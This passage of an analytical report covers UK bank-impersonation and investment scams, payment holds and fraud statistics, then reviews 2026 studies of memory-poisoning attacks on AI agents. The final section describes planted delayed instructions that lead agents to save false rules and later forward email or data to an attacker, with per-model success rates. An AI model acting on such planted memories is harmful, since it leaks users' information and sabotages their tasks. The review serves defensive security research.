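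Lloyds doesn't mention a hold on any of these payments. A day's wait before each would have added eight days to a deception that had already lasted five months. Checks on the payee would have found a real jeweller. NatWest made this point in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4857129* about a customer who bought gold from a genuine business and then gave it to the fraudster's representative. He too had told branch staff that nobody had coached him.

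Some victims find out much sooner. Ruth, another Which? interviewee, sent £9,000 on a Saturday and discovered the scam on Monday, when she went to her branch for an appointment the caller had pretended to book. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *How we helped with a complaint about a “safe account” scam*, a woman named Lily sent £9,225 and contacted her bank the next day after a promised call didn't come.

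A two-day hold might not have saved either victim. Their scammers already had the money and no longer needed to keep the story going, but during a hold the scammer is still waiting for payment and has every reason to make the promised call or rearrange the appointment. Extra time seems most likely to make people reconsider when the hold also gets them away from the caller.

### When a genuine notice helps the caller

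Ruth's caller told her in advance what each screen of her bank's payment process would show, including the fraud warning. When the warning appeared, it confirmed that he knew how the bank worked.

Aliyah, a 19-year-old student, sent a scammer £1,000 in instalments. He told her that she would see a warning on the first payment and that he would remove it for the next. The warning disappeared only because her bank didn't repeat it for a payee she had already paid. She later told Which? that this made it seem as if he controlled her account.

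Other genuine messages can have the same effect. In a case before the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, a caller told Ms B to expect a security code. The bank then sent her one, because codes were a normal part of logging in. Lily saw a warning that the name she had entered didn't match the recipient's account, but her caller said this was normal because the account was still being set up.

Anyone with an account at the same bank can learn what its screens say, so a caller's correct prediction of the next screen is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose a victim thinks there is a 50% chance that the caller is genuine. If the victim assumes that all real bank staff but only 1 in 20 impostors could predict the screen, one correct prediction should make the victim about 95% sure that the caller is genuine. But if every impostor can predict it, the chance is still 50%.

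Callers can also predict hold notices easily, since many banks publish their rules. But a bank can write a notice that contradicts the story a caller is likely to tell. "We have delayed your payment" fits almost anything a caller might have said. A notice saying that the bank never asks customers to move money for safety, or to lie to its staff, is harder to explain away. Better wording isn't enough on its own, though, since the Co-op customer heard a similar warning four times.

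### Callers posing as Coinbase staff

Customer data makes an impostor more convincing. Coinbase (2025), a cryptocurrency exchange, said in a regulatory filing that an attacker had apparently paid support workers outside the United States to copy customer information from its systems. The information included names, phone numbers, images of identity documents, balances and transaction histories. The attacker did not get passwords or private keys, and the workers had no access to customers' funds.

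To profit from the customers themselves, an attacker would have to persuade them to move their own money. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to affected customers, says that attackers want the kind of information stolen in the breach to "appear credible". Ruth had trusted her caller after he listed her recent transactions, and a stolen transaction history would let a fake Coinbase employee do the same. Coinbase promised to repay eligible customers who had sent money to the attacker because of the breach. Its preliminary estimate of the total cost, including repairs to its systems, was $180 million to $400 million.

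Neither the filing nor the letter mentions a withdrawal wait, so they don't show whether one stopped any of these thefts or whether a caller talked a victim through one. Help Net Security's *Coinbase suffers data breach, gets extorted (but won’t pay)* (2025) reported that Coinbase, as part of its response, told customers they "may experience delays" while it monitored high-risk transactions.

Affected accounts also got compulsory scam warnings and extra identity checks on large withdrawals. The identity checks are good protection against account takeover, but a deceived owner will pass them. The warnings are more relevant here, though callers can coach victims past them just as they do with a bank's warnings.

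Coinbase also advised customers to turn on its allowlist and add only wallets they fully controlled. In December 2025, prosecutors in New York charged Ronald Spektor, 23, with stealing nearly $16 million from about 100 Coinbase users. According to the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office's *Brooklyn Man Charged with Stealing nearly $16 Million* (2025), he posed as a Coinbase representative and persuaded people to move their cryptocurrency to new wallets. They believed only they could open the wallets, but he allegedly had access too. One man received several fake login codes by text just before the call, which helped convince him that someone had his password.

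These are allegations, and the prosecutors didn't connect them to the leaked data or mention any withdrawal delay. If the allegations are true, an allowlist alone would have been weak protection, because victims would willingly have added a wallet they believed was their own. A delay before the first withdrawal to that wallet would have given victims who suspected something time to check with Coinbase.

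A delay can matter a great deal when something interrupts the call. Fortune's *A Coinbase user thought he called customer support* (2024) describes a man who lost more than $100,000 in cryptocurrency and cash in under 20 minutes. He hung up only when his bank, Wells Fargo, called about unusual activity. Even a one-hour hold on the cryptocurrency would probably still have been in place when the bank called.

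### Questions a caller can't easily prepare for

Asking customers whether someone has coached them takes little effort and is worth doing, but scammers are more likely to expect that question than any other. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5661540*, the ombudsman said that a bank can't always take a customer's explanation at face value, because the customer may be repeating a scammer's script. HSBC should have warned Mrs C about safe-account scams and the use of fake police officers, even though she was paying a long-established local business. The ombudsman doubted that she would have answered questions truthfully, but a warning about common scams doesn't depend on truthful answers.

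Scammers should find it harder to prepare a victim for a request for evidence than for a question. The Co-op customer could talk about an invoice, but the bank might have learned more by asking to see it and comparing it with the name on the receiving account, which belonged to an individual. A scammer could forge an invoice, but that takes longer than suggesting an answer over the phone. Banks could also treat a call that drops straight after a difficult question as a mild warning sign. Many innocent calls drop too, so a dropped call would justify asking another question more than refusing the payment.

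It would help banks to know when a customer is on the phone with someone else. UK Finance describes a project called Scams Signal, which gives banks real-time signals from mobile networks. If a bank could see that a customer was on a long call, it could wait for the call to end before asking its questions. This wouldn't catch everyone, because mobile network signals wouldn't show a landline call like the one Mr B's fake Chase employee used to complete the scam.

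### Calling back, and proof in the app

Checking an incoming number is poor protection, because scammers can make a call appear to come from any number. Lily checked the number that called her, and it matched. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5006163*, people posing as staff of the UK's financial regulator suggested that a sceptical victim look up their number.

Ending the call and dialling the bank is a much better check than comparing the caller's number with the bank's. *Scammer impersonates staff, bank told to reimburse $30,000* (Edmunds, 2025) describes a New Zealand woman who also found that her caller's number matched the one on her bank's website. She became suspicious when he mentioned a safe account, and she learned that it was a scam when she rang the bank herself. He had already taken $30,000 from her credit card, but she didn't go along with the transfer.

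The phone number has to come from a reliable source, such as the back of a bank card. The man in the Fortune story made the call himself but had found the number in a search advert.

A banking app can make it easier to check a caller by showing whether the bank is on the phone to the customer at that moment. The customer doesn't need to find a number or judge a voice. But a caller who says the bank's staff are corrupt can also say a secret investigation won't show up in the app. The check will probably work best in the first minute of a call, before the victim has accepted the story. Banks would also have to show every genuine call in the app, or customers would learn to ignore the check.

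### Bringing in a third person

Scammers work hard to keep other people away from the victim. Aliyah's caller had her send her sister out of the room. This suggests that a relative or branch employee could be a serious obstacle, because the scammer has had no chance to win their trust.

Britain does this on a large scale through the Banking Protocol, which trains staff at banks, building societies, credit unions and post offices to spot customers who may be the target of a crime and alert the police. According to UK Finance, the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests in 2025 and prevented the theft of £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call.

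In April 2025, for example, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came into a branch because the company wanted another £15,000. Staff called the police, who arrested two roofers waiting outside in a van. The scheme covers much more than impersonation, so the £58.8 million can't be credited to stopping fake bank staff. The figure also doesn't show how many customers would have backed out anyway or paid later by another route. Customers who pay through an app may never meet branch staff.

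Some victims don't believe they are being defrauded even when told in person. In one case before the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, the bank blocked the accounts of a customer, Mr S, and met with him and the police, but he still wasn't convinced. The bank then unblocked his current account but kept the block on his savings, a sensible compromise that limited what he could lose.

A hold at one bank also doesn't apply at others. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5092834*, a payment provider restricted a customer's cryptocurrency payment and told her to visit a branch for further checks. She sent the money through another provider instead.

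Customers could choose a trusted contact before any scammer calls, as members of Singapore's Central Provident Fund already can. If the bank automatically notified that contact whenever it held a large payment, the contact would find out even if the victim had promised to keep quiet. This would reduce the customer's privacy, and a trusted relative can also be a thief, so the contact should probably be able to ask questions but not move money.

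### What happens to people whose payments are held

Losses to scammers posing as police or bank staff fell by 18% in 2025 to £55.5 million, the lowest total UK Finance has reported. UK Finance says advertising campaigns and warnings during payments probably caused the fall. This is plausible, but UK Finance doesn't compare customers who saw the warnings with those who didn't.

In its figures, the average loss also roughly doubled between 2021 and 2025, from about £4,700 to £9,200, while the number of cases fell by 80%. Perhaps warnings now stop the less convincing scams but not the ones with skilled coaching. Scammers may also have started choosing richer victims. The decline in cases may not last, since police and bank impersonation cases at Lloyds were 18% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

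To distinguish between these explanations, a bank could randomly assign held payments different warnings or waiting times, then record how many customers cancelled and how many later reported fraud. It would also need to track money moved to other accounts, or it would count someone like the customer who switched providers as a success.

The published cases are a poor substitute because they mostly describe people who paid.

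| Customer | What the bank or provider did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The Co-op customer | Held two payments and spoke to him four times | He lost £12,013 |
| Mr B, Chase | Held the payment, gave written and spoken warnings | He sent £25,000 |
| Mrs E, HSBC | Held a payment and told her to visit a branch, according to its notes | She made another payment the next day |
| Ms T, NatWest International | Held £1,075 overnight and spoke to her | The bank released it to a rental scammer |
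| Mr S, Channel Islands | Blocked his accounts and met him with the police | One block stayed in place |

Mrs E, who lost over £17,000 to people posing as her telecoms company, denies that HSBC discussed scams with her, and the bank couldn't produce recordings. In a provisional decision, the ombudsman thought the conversation probably took place, but that even an effective warning would have failed because the scammers were in constant contact with her (Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6063761*). Ms T, in the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman's *Ombudsman Decision*, was deceived about a landlord rather than her bank.

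Individual ombudsman complaints don't show how often a hold persuades coached customers to cancel. If it persuaded 90 out of 100, the other 10 might complain. There would be more complaints if it persuaded only 10, but each would describe much the same experience. UK Finance's case counts have a similar gap because they include only customers who lost money, which leaves out anyone who cancelled during a hold and lost nothing.

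## Whether UK fraud moved from stolen access to persuaded payments

If banks make it harder to empty an account with a stolen login, criminals may turn to persuading the owner to send the money. Annual figures from UK Finance seem to show this happening in Britain. Between 2020 and 2025, losses to unauthorised fraud fell from £783.8 million to £703.4 million, while losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose from £420.7 million to £576.4 million. APP fraud's share of the total rose from 35% to 45%. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, quoted by UK Finance (2026), also thinks criminals have made this shift.

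The figures for the years in between, and for individual types of scam, support a much weaker claim.

### What displacement means

Criminologists call this kind of shift displacement, which means that crime changes place, time, target or method because somebody has blocked the original route. For example, a burglar who finds new locks on one street may try the next street. A move from stolen logins to persuaded payments would be a change of method, which is called tactical displacement.

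Displacement is less common than people tend to assume. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier. They found possible displacement in 26% of the tests for it. In 27% they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also falls among targets that the measure didn't cover.

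CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a later review of studies published up to March 2021, found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it (55%). That share may be high partly because a study counted if it found displacement of any kind. Of the 33 studies that looked for a diffusion of benefits, 30 found it.

Most of this research is about places. CREST found only three studies in which offenders changed tactics, including one about pirates, so there is little evidence that applies to fraud. Displacement could be easier in fraud than in street crime because an online criminal doesn't have to travel to find another victim, but it could also be harder because running a fake investment scheme takes different skills from using a stolen password.

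A good test of displacement compares three groups: newly protected targets, targets that criminals might turn to instead, and similar targets that the measure didn't affect. National fraud figures have no unaffected group, because the big banks all tightened their controls over the same years. The figures can still show whether fraud fell and rose at the times and in the categories that displacement would predict.

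### Six years of losses

The table gives UK Finance's figures in millions of pounds. Remote banking fraud, which is part of the unauthorised total, means a criminal got into someone's account online, by phone or through an app and transferred money out.

| Year | Unauthorised | APP | APP share of total | Remote banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 783.8 | 420.7 | 35% | 197.3 |
| 2021 | 730.4 | 583.2 | 44% | 199.5 |
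| 2022 | 726.9 | 485.2 | 40% | 163.1 |
| 2023 | 708.7 | 459.7 | 39% | 151.7 |
| 2024 | 744.2 | 484.0 | 39% | 143.5 |
| 2025 | 703.4 | 576.4 | 45% | 104.4 |

APP losses were slightly higher in 2021 than in 2025, so a comparison that starts in 2021 instead of 2020 shows both kinds of fraud falling. The two totals also moved in the same direction in three of the five years, whereas they should tend to move in opposite directions if pressure on one kind regularly pushed criminals into the other.

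Card fraud makes up most of the unauthorised total, and card losses were about £21 million higher in 2025 than in 2020. The fall in unauthorised losses came almost entirely from remote banking, where losses nearly halved. Remote banking fraud is the category closest to the account takeovers that security delays were built to stop, so it is a better test of displacement than the total. Remote banking losses moved in the same direction as APP losses until 2023, then in the opposite direction in 2024 and 2025, which is the best evidence of displacement in the series.

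In 2025, remote banking losses fell by 27%, although the number of cases rose by 11% to 37,646. The average loss dropped from about £4,250 to £2,770. Criminals were still getting into accounts but were taking less from each one. Delays, transfer limits or faster detection could explain this. Unauthorised fraud as a whole followed a similar pattern, and Which? (2026) suggests this may be because criminals are choosing smaller transactions to avoid banks' defences.

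UK Finance also publishes the value of fraud that banks prevented. Prevented and successful remote banking fraud together came to £408.9 million in 2024 and £344.6 million in 2025, so the value of attempted fraud fell by 16%. Banks stopped 70% of it in 2025, up from 65% in 2024. If they had still stopped 65%, losses in 2025 would have been about £121 million. On this rough calculation, £23 million of the £39 million fall in losses came from fewer or smaller attempts and £16 million from better prevention. Displacement would reduce attempts, but so would arrests or a shortage of stolen logins.

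The pattern broke in the first half of 2026, when remote banking losses rose by 15% to £56.2 million and cases by 38%, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*, a news report on the half-year figures. APP losses rose by 22% to £316 million in the same period, so the two were moving together again. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* that organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database in those six months, a record for the first half of a year, and that account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase. These are case counts rather than losses, but they don't suggest that criminals are giving up on stolen access.

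### Redirected payments and dishonest payees

UK Finance divides APP fraud into two groups. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay someone legitimate but is tricked into sending the money to a criminal's account. For example, a house buyer might send a deposit to an account they wrongly believe is their solicitor's. In malicious payee fraud, the victim pays the person or company they meant to pay, but that payee is dishonest and never provides the promised goods, investment returns or relationship.

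| Type of scam | Group | Losses in 2020 (£m) | Losses in 2025 (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or police impersonation | Redirection | 90.9 | 55.5 |
| Other impersonation | Redirection | 55.8 | 36.9 |
| Invoice and mandate | Redirection | 68.8 | 41.3 |
| Fake chief executive | Redirection | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Investment | Payee | 109.4 | 221.5 |
| Purchase | Payee | 51.1 | 118.1 |
| Advance fee | Payee | 22.2 | 58.4 |
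| Romance | Payee | 17.8 | 39.2 |

Redirection losses fell by 37% over the period, while payee losses more than doubled. In 2025, losses from the four payee scams grew by 35% to £437 million.

Losses to bank and police impersonation have fallen every year since 2021, by 60% in total, which counts against the idea that account thieves switched to persuading victims to pay. Bank impersonation is the scam most like account takeover, because the criminal is after money already in the victim's account and only has to give the victim a reason to move it. A criminal who had a customer's details but could no longer get past the bank's checks would surely try this first.

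Perhaps the displacement happened one step later, when impersonation also became harder and criminals switched to fake investments. Banks have better tools against redirected payments than against fake investments. Confirmation of payee compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. A customer who thinks she is paying her solicitor will usually see a mismatch if the account belongs to someone else, though a caller may have coached her to ignore it. But a customer paying a fraudulent investment company may type the company's real name and get a match.

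Warnings have the same problem. A bank can tell customers that an impersonator's story about a safe account is false, but it can't tell them that investment companies never ask for money. UK Finance points out that people who trust the payee are likely to pay whatever the warning says.

A hold on the first payment to a new payee also covers a smaller share of a scam's payments when the victim makes many of them. Romance scams averaged 9.7 payments per case in 2025, the most of any type. If all of those went to one recipient, the hold would have applied only to the first. Across all APP fraud, the average rose from 1.6 payments per case in 2020 to 2.1 in 2025.

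Losses from remote banking fraud and redirection fraud fell together, which looks more like a diffusion of benefits than displacement. Both crimes need an account to receive the stolen money, so a bank that gets better at spotting such accounts makes both harder.

### Up 19% or down 21%

The timing of the rise in APP fraud is also uncertain. UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, which for investment and romance scams can be years after the payment. Many cases in the 2025 figures therefore probably began before 2025.

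Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, counted scams by the date they happened. It used data from 23 payment firms covering 95% of Faster Payments, the system that carries most British bank transfers. In the year after October 2024, when refunds for most APP victims became compulsory, average monthly losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The industry's own figures were rising over the same period.

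Investment scams explain much of the contradiction. In the industry figures, APP losses rose by £116.7 million between 2023 and 2025, and investment scams accounted for £113.7 million of that. Frontier Economics found that its data matched the industry's trend once it counted by claim date and left out investment scams.

Neither count is enough to establish what happened to investment scams. The industry figures for 2025 include scams from earlier years, while the evaluation gathered its data in December 2025 and so missed recent scams that nobody had yet reported. UK Finance says late reporting can't by itself explain such a rapid rise, which is plausible but hard to check until the remaining victims come forward. Until then, treating 2025 as the year criminals switched methods would be unwise.

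Frontier Economics found some evidence of a different kind of displacement. The refund rules exclude international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and people interviewed for the evaluation said fraudsters were moving towards such payments. Although criminals have no reason to care who bears the loss, a bank has more reason to block a payment if it would have to refund it.

Losses through international payments rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £69.6 million in 2025. The evaluation estimated that if the refund rules had caused the whole increase in international scams, they would have added £39 million a year in losses, only about half of the £73 million saved. International losses had already nearly doubled by the end of 2024, when the rules had been in force for less than three months, although some banks may have tightened their controls in anticipation.

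### Persuasion inside the card figures

The categories of unauthorised and authorised fraud only partly match the distinction between stolen access and persuasion. When online card payments began to require a one-time code, criminals started tricking customers into reading it out. The criminal then makes the payment, so UK Finance counts it as unauthorised, even though it depended on deceiving the customer. This is probably the clearest change of tactics in the British figures, but comparing the unauthorised and authorised totals doesn't show it.

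Other card scams hardly appear in the statistics. Cavaglieri's *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund* describes callers who pose as bank staff and persuade the victim to approve card payments. Some first have the victim move money to their own account at another bank, which the callers may choose because its controls seem weaker. Others already have the card details, start a payment themselves and tell the victim that approving it in the banking app will block or reverse a fraud. The money often leaves through an electronic money or cryptocurrency account.

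This gets around several defences. A transfer to the customer's own account passes a name check, and a hold on new payees wouldn't normally cover a card payment. The refund rules cover neither step unless the evidence shows that someone else controlled the second account.

Frost told Cavaglieri that better controls on bank transfers had frustrated fraudsters and led them to change tactics, and compared fraud to a balloon that expands in one place when squeezed in another. BioCatch sells fraud detection, so it benefits if banks believe that every improvement creates a need for another. Taken literally, the comparison implies that total fraud stays much the same, but research on displacement suggests that usually only part of the crime moves.

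The figures on authorised card fraud are too limited to test his claim. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 3,653 complaints about it in 2025 against the firms Cavaglieri analysed, and upheld 27% on average. The Ombudsman said complaints about scams that mix payment types were still increasing. Revolut, which had the most complaints, said its authorised card fraud cases had fallen by 35% that year. UK Finance is running pilots to collect data on these scams but couldn't say when it would publish any.

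### Other reasons for the rise

Criminals may have found it easier to reach victims, regardless of what the banks were doing. UK Finance blames fraudulent adverts and social media posts for the growth in investment scams. It has an interest in this explanation because it is campaigning for technology companies to share the cost of fraud, and its data on where scams start are inconclusive. The share of APP cases that started online fell from 78% in 2022 to 66% in 2025, but over the same period the share of losses with no known origin grew from 4% to 24%, enough to hide a large change in either direction.

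Advertising and late reporting seem to be stronger explanations than the possibility that the refund rules may have encouraged more victims to report scams. Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in consumer behaviour had affected reported levels, and only 24% of consumers knew about the policy. Many banks were already refunding customers voluntarily before refunds became compulsory.

If investment scams are also growing in countries with different bank controls, British controls are less likely to have caused the growth in the UK. UK Finance calls malicious payee fraud a global growth industry and mentions campaigns against investment scams in countries including Canada and Malaysia, but it gives no loss figures for other countries.

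Singapore has more usable data, but its figures are hard to compare with Britain's. APP fraud made up only about 8% of British cases in the first half of 2026, while victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of Singapore's scams. This gap exists mainly because the British total counts every misused payment card, so it is almost no evidence of how criminals in the two countries behave. Singapore's data also do not show a simple shift from one method to another, because malware cases both rose and fell under its token delay.

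### How much to credit to delays

Security delays probably contributed to the fall in remote banking losses, but the British figures can't show how much. None of the published series records whether a bank had held the payment. Banks got their new power to delay suspicious payments in 2024, the year refunds became compulsory, and they were also improving other controls. The Paypers reports that UK Finance credits authentication, behavioural analytics and fraud detection with making traditional fraud harder, a list that doesn't include delays.

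By the earlier calculation, better prevention accounted for about £16 million of the £39 million fall in remote banking losses in 2025. Any new or stricter delays can have directly produced only part of that £16 million, though they may also have discouraged some attempts, which would be reflected in the other £23 million. Even if delays had caused the entire fall and all of that money had moved into APP fraud, it would account for less than half of the £92 million rise in APP losses that year. Displaced criminals could have stolen more by the new method than by the old one, but there is no evidence in the figures that they did.

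Banks could find better evidence in the accounts that receive stolen money. If accounts that used to receive unauthorised transfers began to receive persuaded payments soon after a bank introduced a hold, that would suggest the same criminals had changed methods. If the persuaded payments went to entirely different networks, other people would more likely be responsible for the rise in APP fraud.

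## Experiments with delayed instructions planted in an AI agent's memory

When an AI agent operates an account, an attacker can try to deceive the agent instead of the owner or the bank. One way is to plant a false instruction in the agent's persistent memory. The instruction may have a delayed trigger, a condition that keeps it inactive until a later event, such as the user's next request to send an email. By then, the web page or document that carried the instruction may be gone.

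Several research groups tested such attacks in 2026. Agents often saved the planted instruction and often followed it later, but the rates varied widely with the model, the task and how the product handled memory.

### Writing, retrieving and acting

A delayed attack on an agent's memory has to get through three stages:

1. The agent, or a program that manages its memory, writes the false memory.
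2. In a later session, the memory system retrieves it and shows it to the model.
3. The agent acts on it.

The chance that an attempt gets through all three is the product of three conditional rates:

End-to-end rate = share written × share of written memories retrieved × share of retrieved memories acted on

For example, suppose an agent writes 95% of the false memories, the system retrieves 80% of those, and the agent acts on 70% of the ones retrieved. The end-to-end rate is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.53, so the attack succeeds only slightly more than half the time, even though the rate at each stage is high. A defence therefore needs to work well at only one stage. Cutting only the writing rate to 5% would lower the end-to-end rate to about 3%.

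The success rate for each stage has to be measured on attempts that passed the previous stage. Multiplying rates from separate samples can give the wrong overall rate, because the instructions an agent is most likely to save to memory may also be the ones it is most likely to follow.

### An attacker who controls one document

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested all three stages with an attacker who controls only content the agent will read, such as a document, web page or email. The attacker can't see or change the agent's memory and takes no part in the later session. The user shares the document and asks an ordinary question about it.

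The researchers built 700 pairs, each with a realistic document and a false memory that the attacker wants the agent to save. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned behaviour, such as favouring a brand or believing something untrue about the user. In the other 200, it concerned agent actions, such as sending data to an outsider or sabotaging a task. The documents came from 15 sources, including legal filings, news articles and computer code.

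For the later stages, the researchers ran 400 tests per model in new sessions without the original document. Half were conversations of three to six turns, and half were tasks in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers. In half of each group, the user's request was related to the false memory. Another language model judged the results, and its judgments matched those of human annotators in 97.5% of the agent-action cases they checked.

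The table gives the writing rates when the model managed its own memory, and the end-to-end rates when the later request was related to the false memory.

| Model | Written: behaviour | Written: agent actions | End to end: behaviour | End to end: agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 52.0% | 3.0% |
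| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | Not given | Not given |

A high writing rate doesn't always lead to a high end-to-end rate. GPT-5.4 saved nearly every false memory about behaviour, but fewer than half of them affected a related conversation. Gemini saved fewer but had the highest end-to-end rate, because it followed most of the ones it retrieved.

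The two halves of the table also use somewhat different writing rates. For agent actions on GPT-5.4, the end-to-end calculation uses a writing rate of about 80%, not 97%. It is based on one fixed version of the attack, which may differ from the version used for the main writing results.

The same problem affects the most striking result for Sonnet 4.6. Pulipaka and colleagues mention only 15 successful writes among its 200 agent-action pairs. That number matches the total when a pair is counted as a success if any version of the attack works on it. The version in the main results succeeded 13 times, and the one in the end-to-end calculation succeeded 6 times. All three counts are low, so the difference hardly affects the conclusion that Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to attack in this way.

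Sonnet was protected almost entirely by how rarely it saved false memories. In the end-to-end calculation for related tasks, it saved 3 of 100 false memories about agent actions, then retrieved and acted on all 3. When the researchers supplied false memories that it might never have saved itself, it acted on 60% of them in related tasks. An attacker who had another way to add memories would therefore have had a good chance of succeeding.

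The product around the model also affects how often false memories are saved. When a separate program decided what to save, every model's writing rate fell. For agent actions on GPT-5.5, it fell from 91.5% to 46.5%. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's products.

### What the 60–89% figure measures

The paper describes one of its main results in two incompatible ways. According to the abstract, agents carried out the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of cases in which the system had retrieved the false memory, but according to the introduction, that range is how often the system retrieved false memories.

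The results support the abstract. For agent actions related to the user's request, the memory system retrieved 94–98% of the false memories. The models then acted on between 60% (Sonnet 4.6) and 89% (Gemini) of those shown to them. The 60–89% range therefore excludes attempts that failed at an earlier stage. Kimi had the highest end-to-end rate for agent actions, at 66%. Its false memories were written in 83% of attempts, 97.6% of those were retrieved, and the model acted on 81.5% of the retrieved ones.

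The range also applies only to related tasks. When the request was unrelated to the false memory, models acted on the memory in 6–17% of agent tests, even when it was in their context. End-to-end rates fell to 0–5% for agent actions and to 1% or less for behaviour.

This is partly because the memory system used a model to select relevant memories, which usually left out the unrelated ones. A cruder system that always returned the five memories most similar to the request retrieved 98–99% of the false memories about agent actions in unrelated tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that this kind of retrieval could raise the end-to-end rate for unrelated tasks to 27.5% on Gemini. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes an acting rate based on only 12 retrieved memories, and the measured end-to-end rate was 7% when the researchers gave Gemini every memory.

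The type of work also made a large difference. Averaged over the six models, agents acted on the false memory in 90% of server administration tests, 59% of financial analysis tests and 9% of social media management tests. Each area had only 30 to 60 tests, so the order of the areas between the highest and lowest is uncertain.

The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the companies' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22. The attack could therefore work outside a test program, but these rates can't be compared with the ones above because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

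### Four sessions with a forwarding rule

Pulipaka and colleagues went straight from planting a memory to testing it. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, put two harmless sessions in between.

In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up company compliance rules and save them to memory. The agent searched a small collection of documents in which the attacker had planted a false rule about forwarding email. The next two sessions involved unrelated office tasks. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status email. The attack succeeded if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address. Each session began with an empty conversation, but the memory and the documents carried over.

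This set-up makes it much easier to plant an instruction in the agent's memory than Pulipaka's test did, because the user had told the agent to save whatever rules it found. The collection held only three documents, two of them malicious, so the agent was almost certain to find the false rule. The rates at which it saved the rule are therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed elsewhere.

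Leong tested 29 versions of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over the internet, with 410 runs in total. Seven leaked information to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, eleven leaked less often, and eleven never leaked. Most of the models that stored the attacker's address also sent something to it, but some sent nothing.

| Model | Attacker's address in memory | Leaks when asked for a draft | Leaks when asked to send |
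|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |

### Why planting and acting came apart

In Leong's original test, GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 sent no email in 80 runs, and GPT-5.6-sol sent one, to the right team. The user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no news about the project, so the models had little reason to send email. All three would have looked safe if Leong had stopped after this test.

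Leong then ran a follow-up in which the user supplied three project updates and asked the agent to send the email. All three models now leaked, and GPT-5.4 did so every time. The zeros in the original test occurred because the agent had no occasion to send the email, and the stored rule was still dangerous. Leong designed the follow-up after seeing the first results. It introduced the updates and the request to send together, so it can't show which made the difference.

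Whether a run leaked was also linked to what the model had stored. In some runs GPT-5.6-sol saved the rule with a note to verify it first, and other models saved a warning about the attacker's address. In the follow-up with GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku, 11 of the 17 runs with a plain forwarding rule in memory led to a leak. None of the 23 runs with a warning, a request for verification or no record of the address did. This is only an association, since the caution that made a model add a note could also have stopped it from sending later.

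Some models called the tool for saving memories but never stored the attacker's address. Counting those calls as successful writes would have made GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.6-luna look as if they stored the rule and then resisted it. Claude Opus 4.5 saved nothing and usually said it was refusing. Claude Opus 5 is harder to classify because a content filter ended every session in which it retrieved a document.

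Newer models weren't consistently safer. GPT-5 leaked in one run of ten and its successor, GPT-5.1, leaked in all ten, although both had the attacker's address in memory every time. Smaller differences between models mean little with ten runs each.

Leong's earlier results show how easily such a test can go wrong. An error had made the memory tool discard the rule and store only a label. GPT-5.1 leaked in none of ten runs with the error and in all ten without it, so Leong repeated the whole evaluation for the October 2026 revision. An even earlier screening of 21 models had found no leaks in 210 runs because the malicious document wasn't in the collection.

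### What each attacker is assumed to be able to do

Three other 2026 studies make different assumptions about the attacker, which affects how far their results apply to a real account.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, the attack that takes the least work to carry out. The attacker sends an email or calendar invitation to a person whose assistant processes the inbox automatically. The user doesn't have to open or share anything. In one example, the email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. This closely resembles the invoice fraud that Lloyds Bank warns businesses about, except that the assistant updates the details instead of a person.

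Across five agent designs and four language models, about 98% of the false memories were stored and about 60% later became active. The paper's abstract defines activation as retrieval, but its introduction defines it as retrieval that also influences what the agent does. The 60% is therefore hard to compare with Pulipaka's figures, which measure retrieval and action separately.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a text, PDF or image and waits for a user to give it to an agent. The attacker can't question the agent or see its answers. The researchers tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but ran both with models from DeepSeek and Qwen, so the results don't apply to Claude models.

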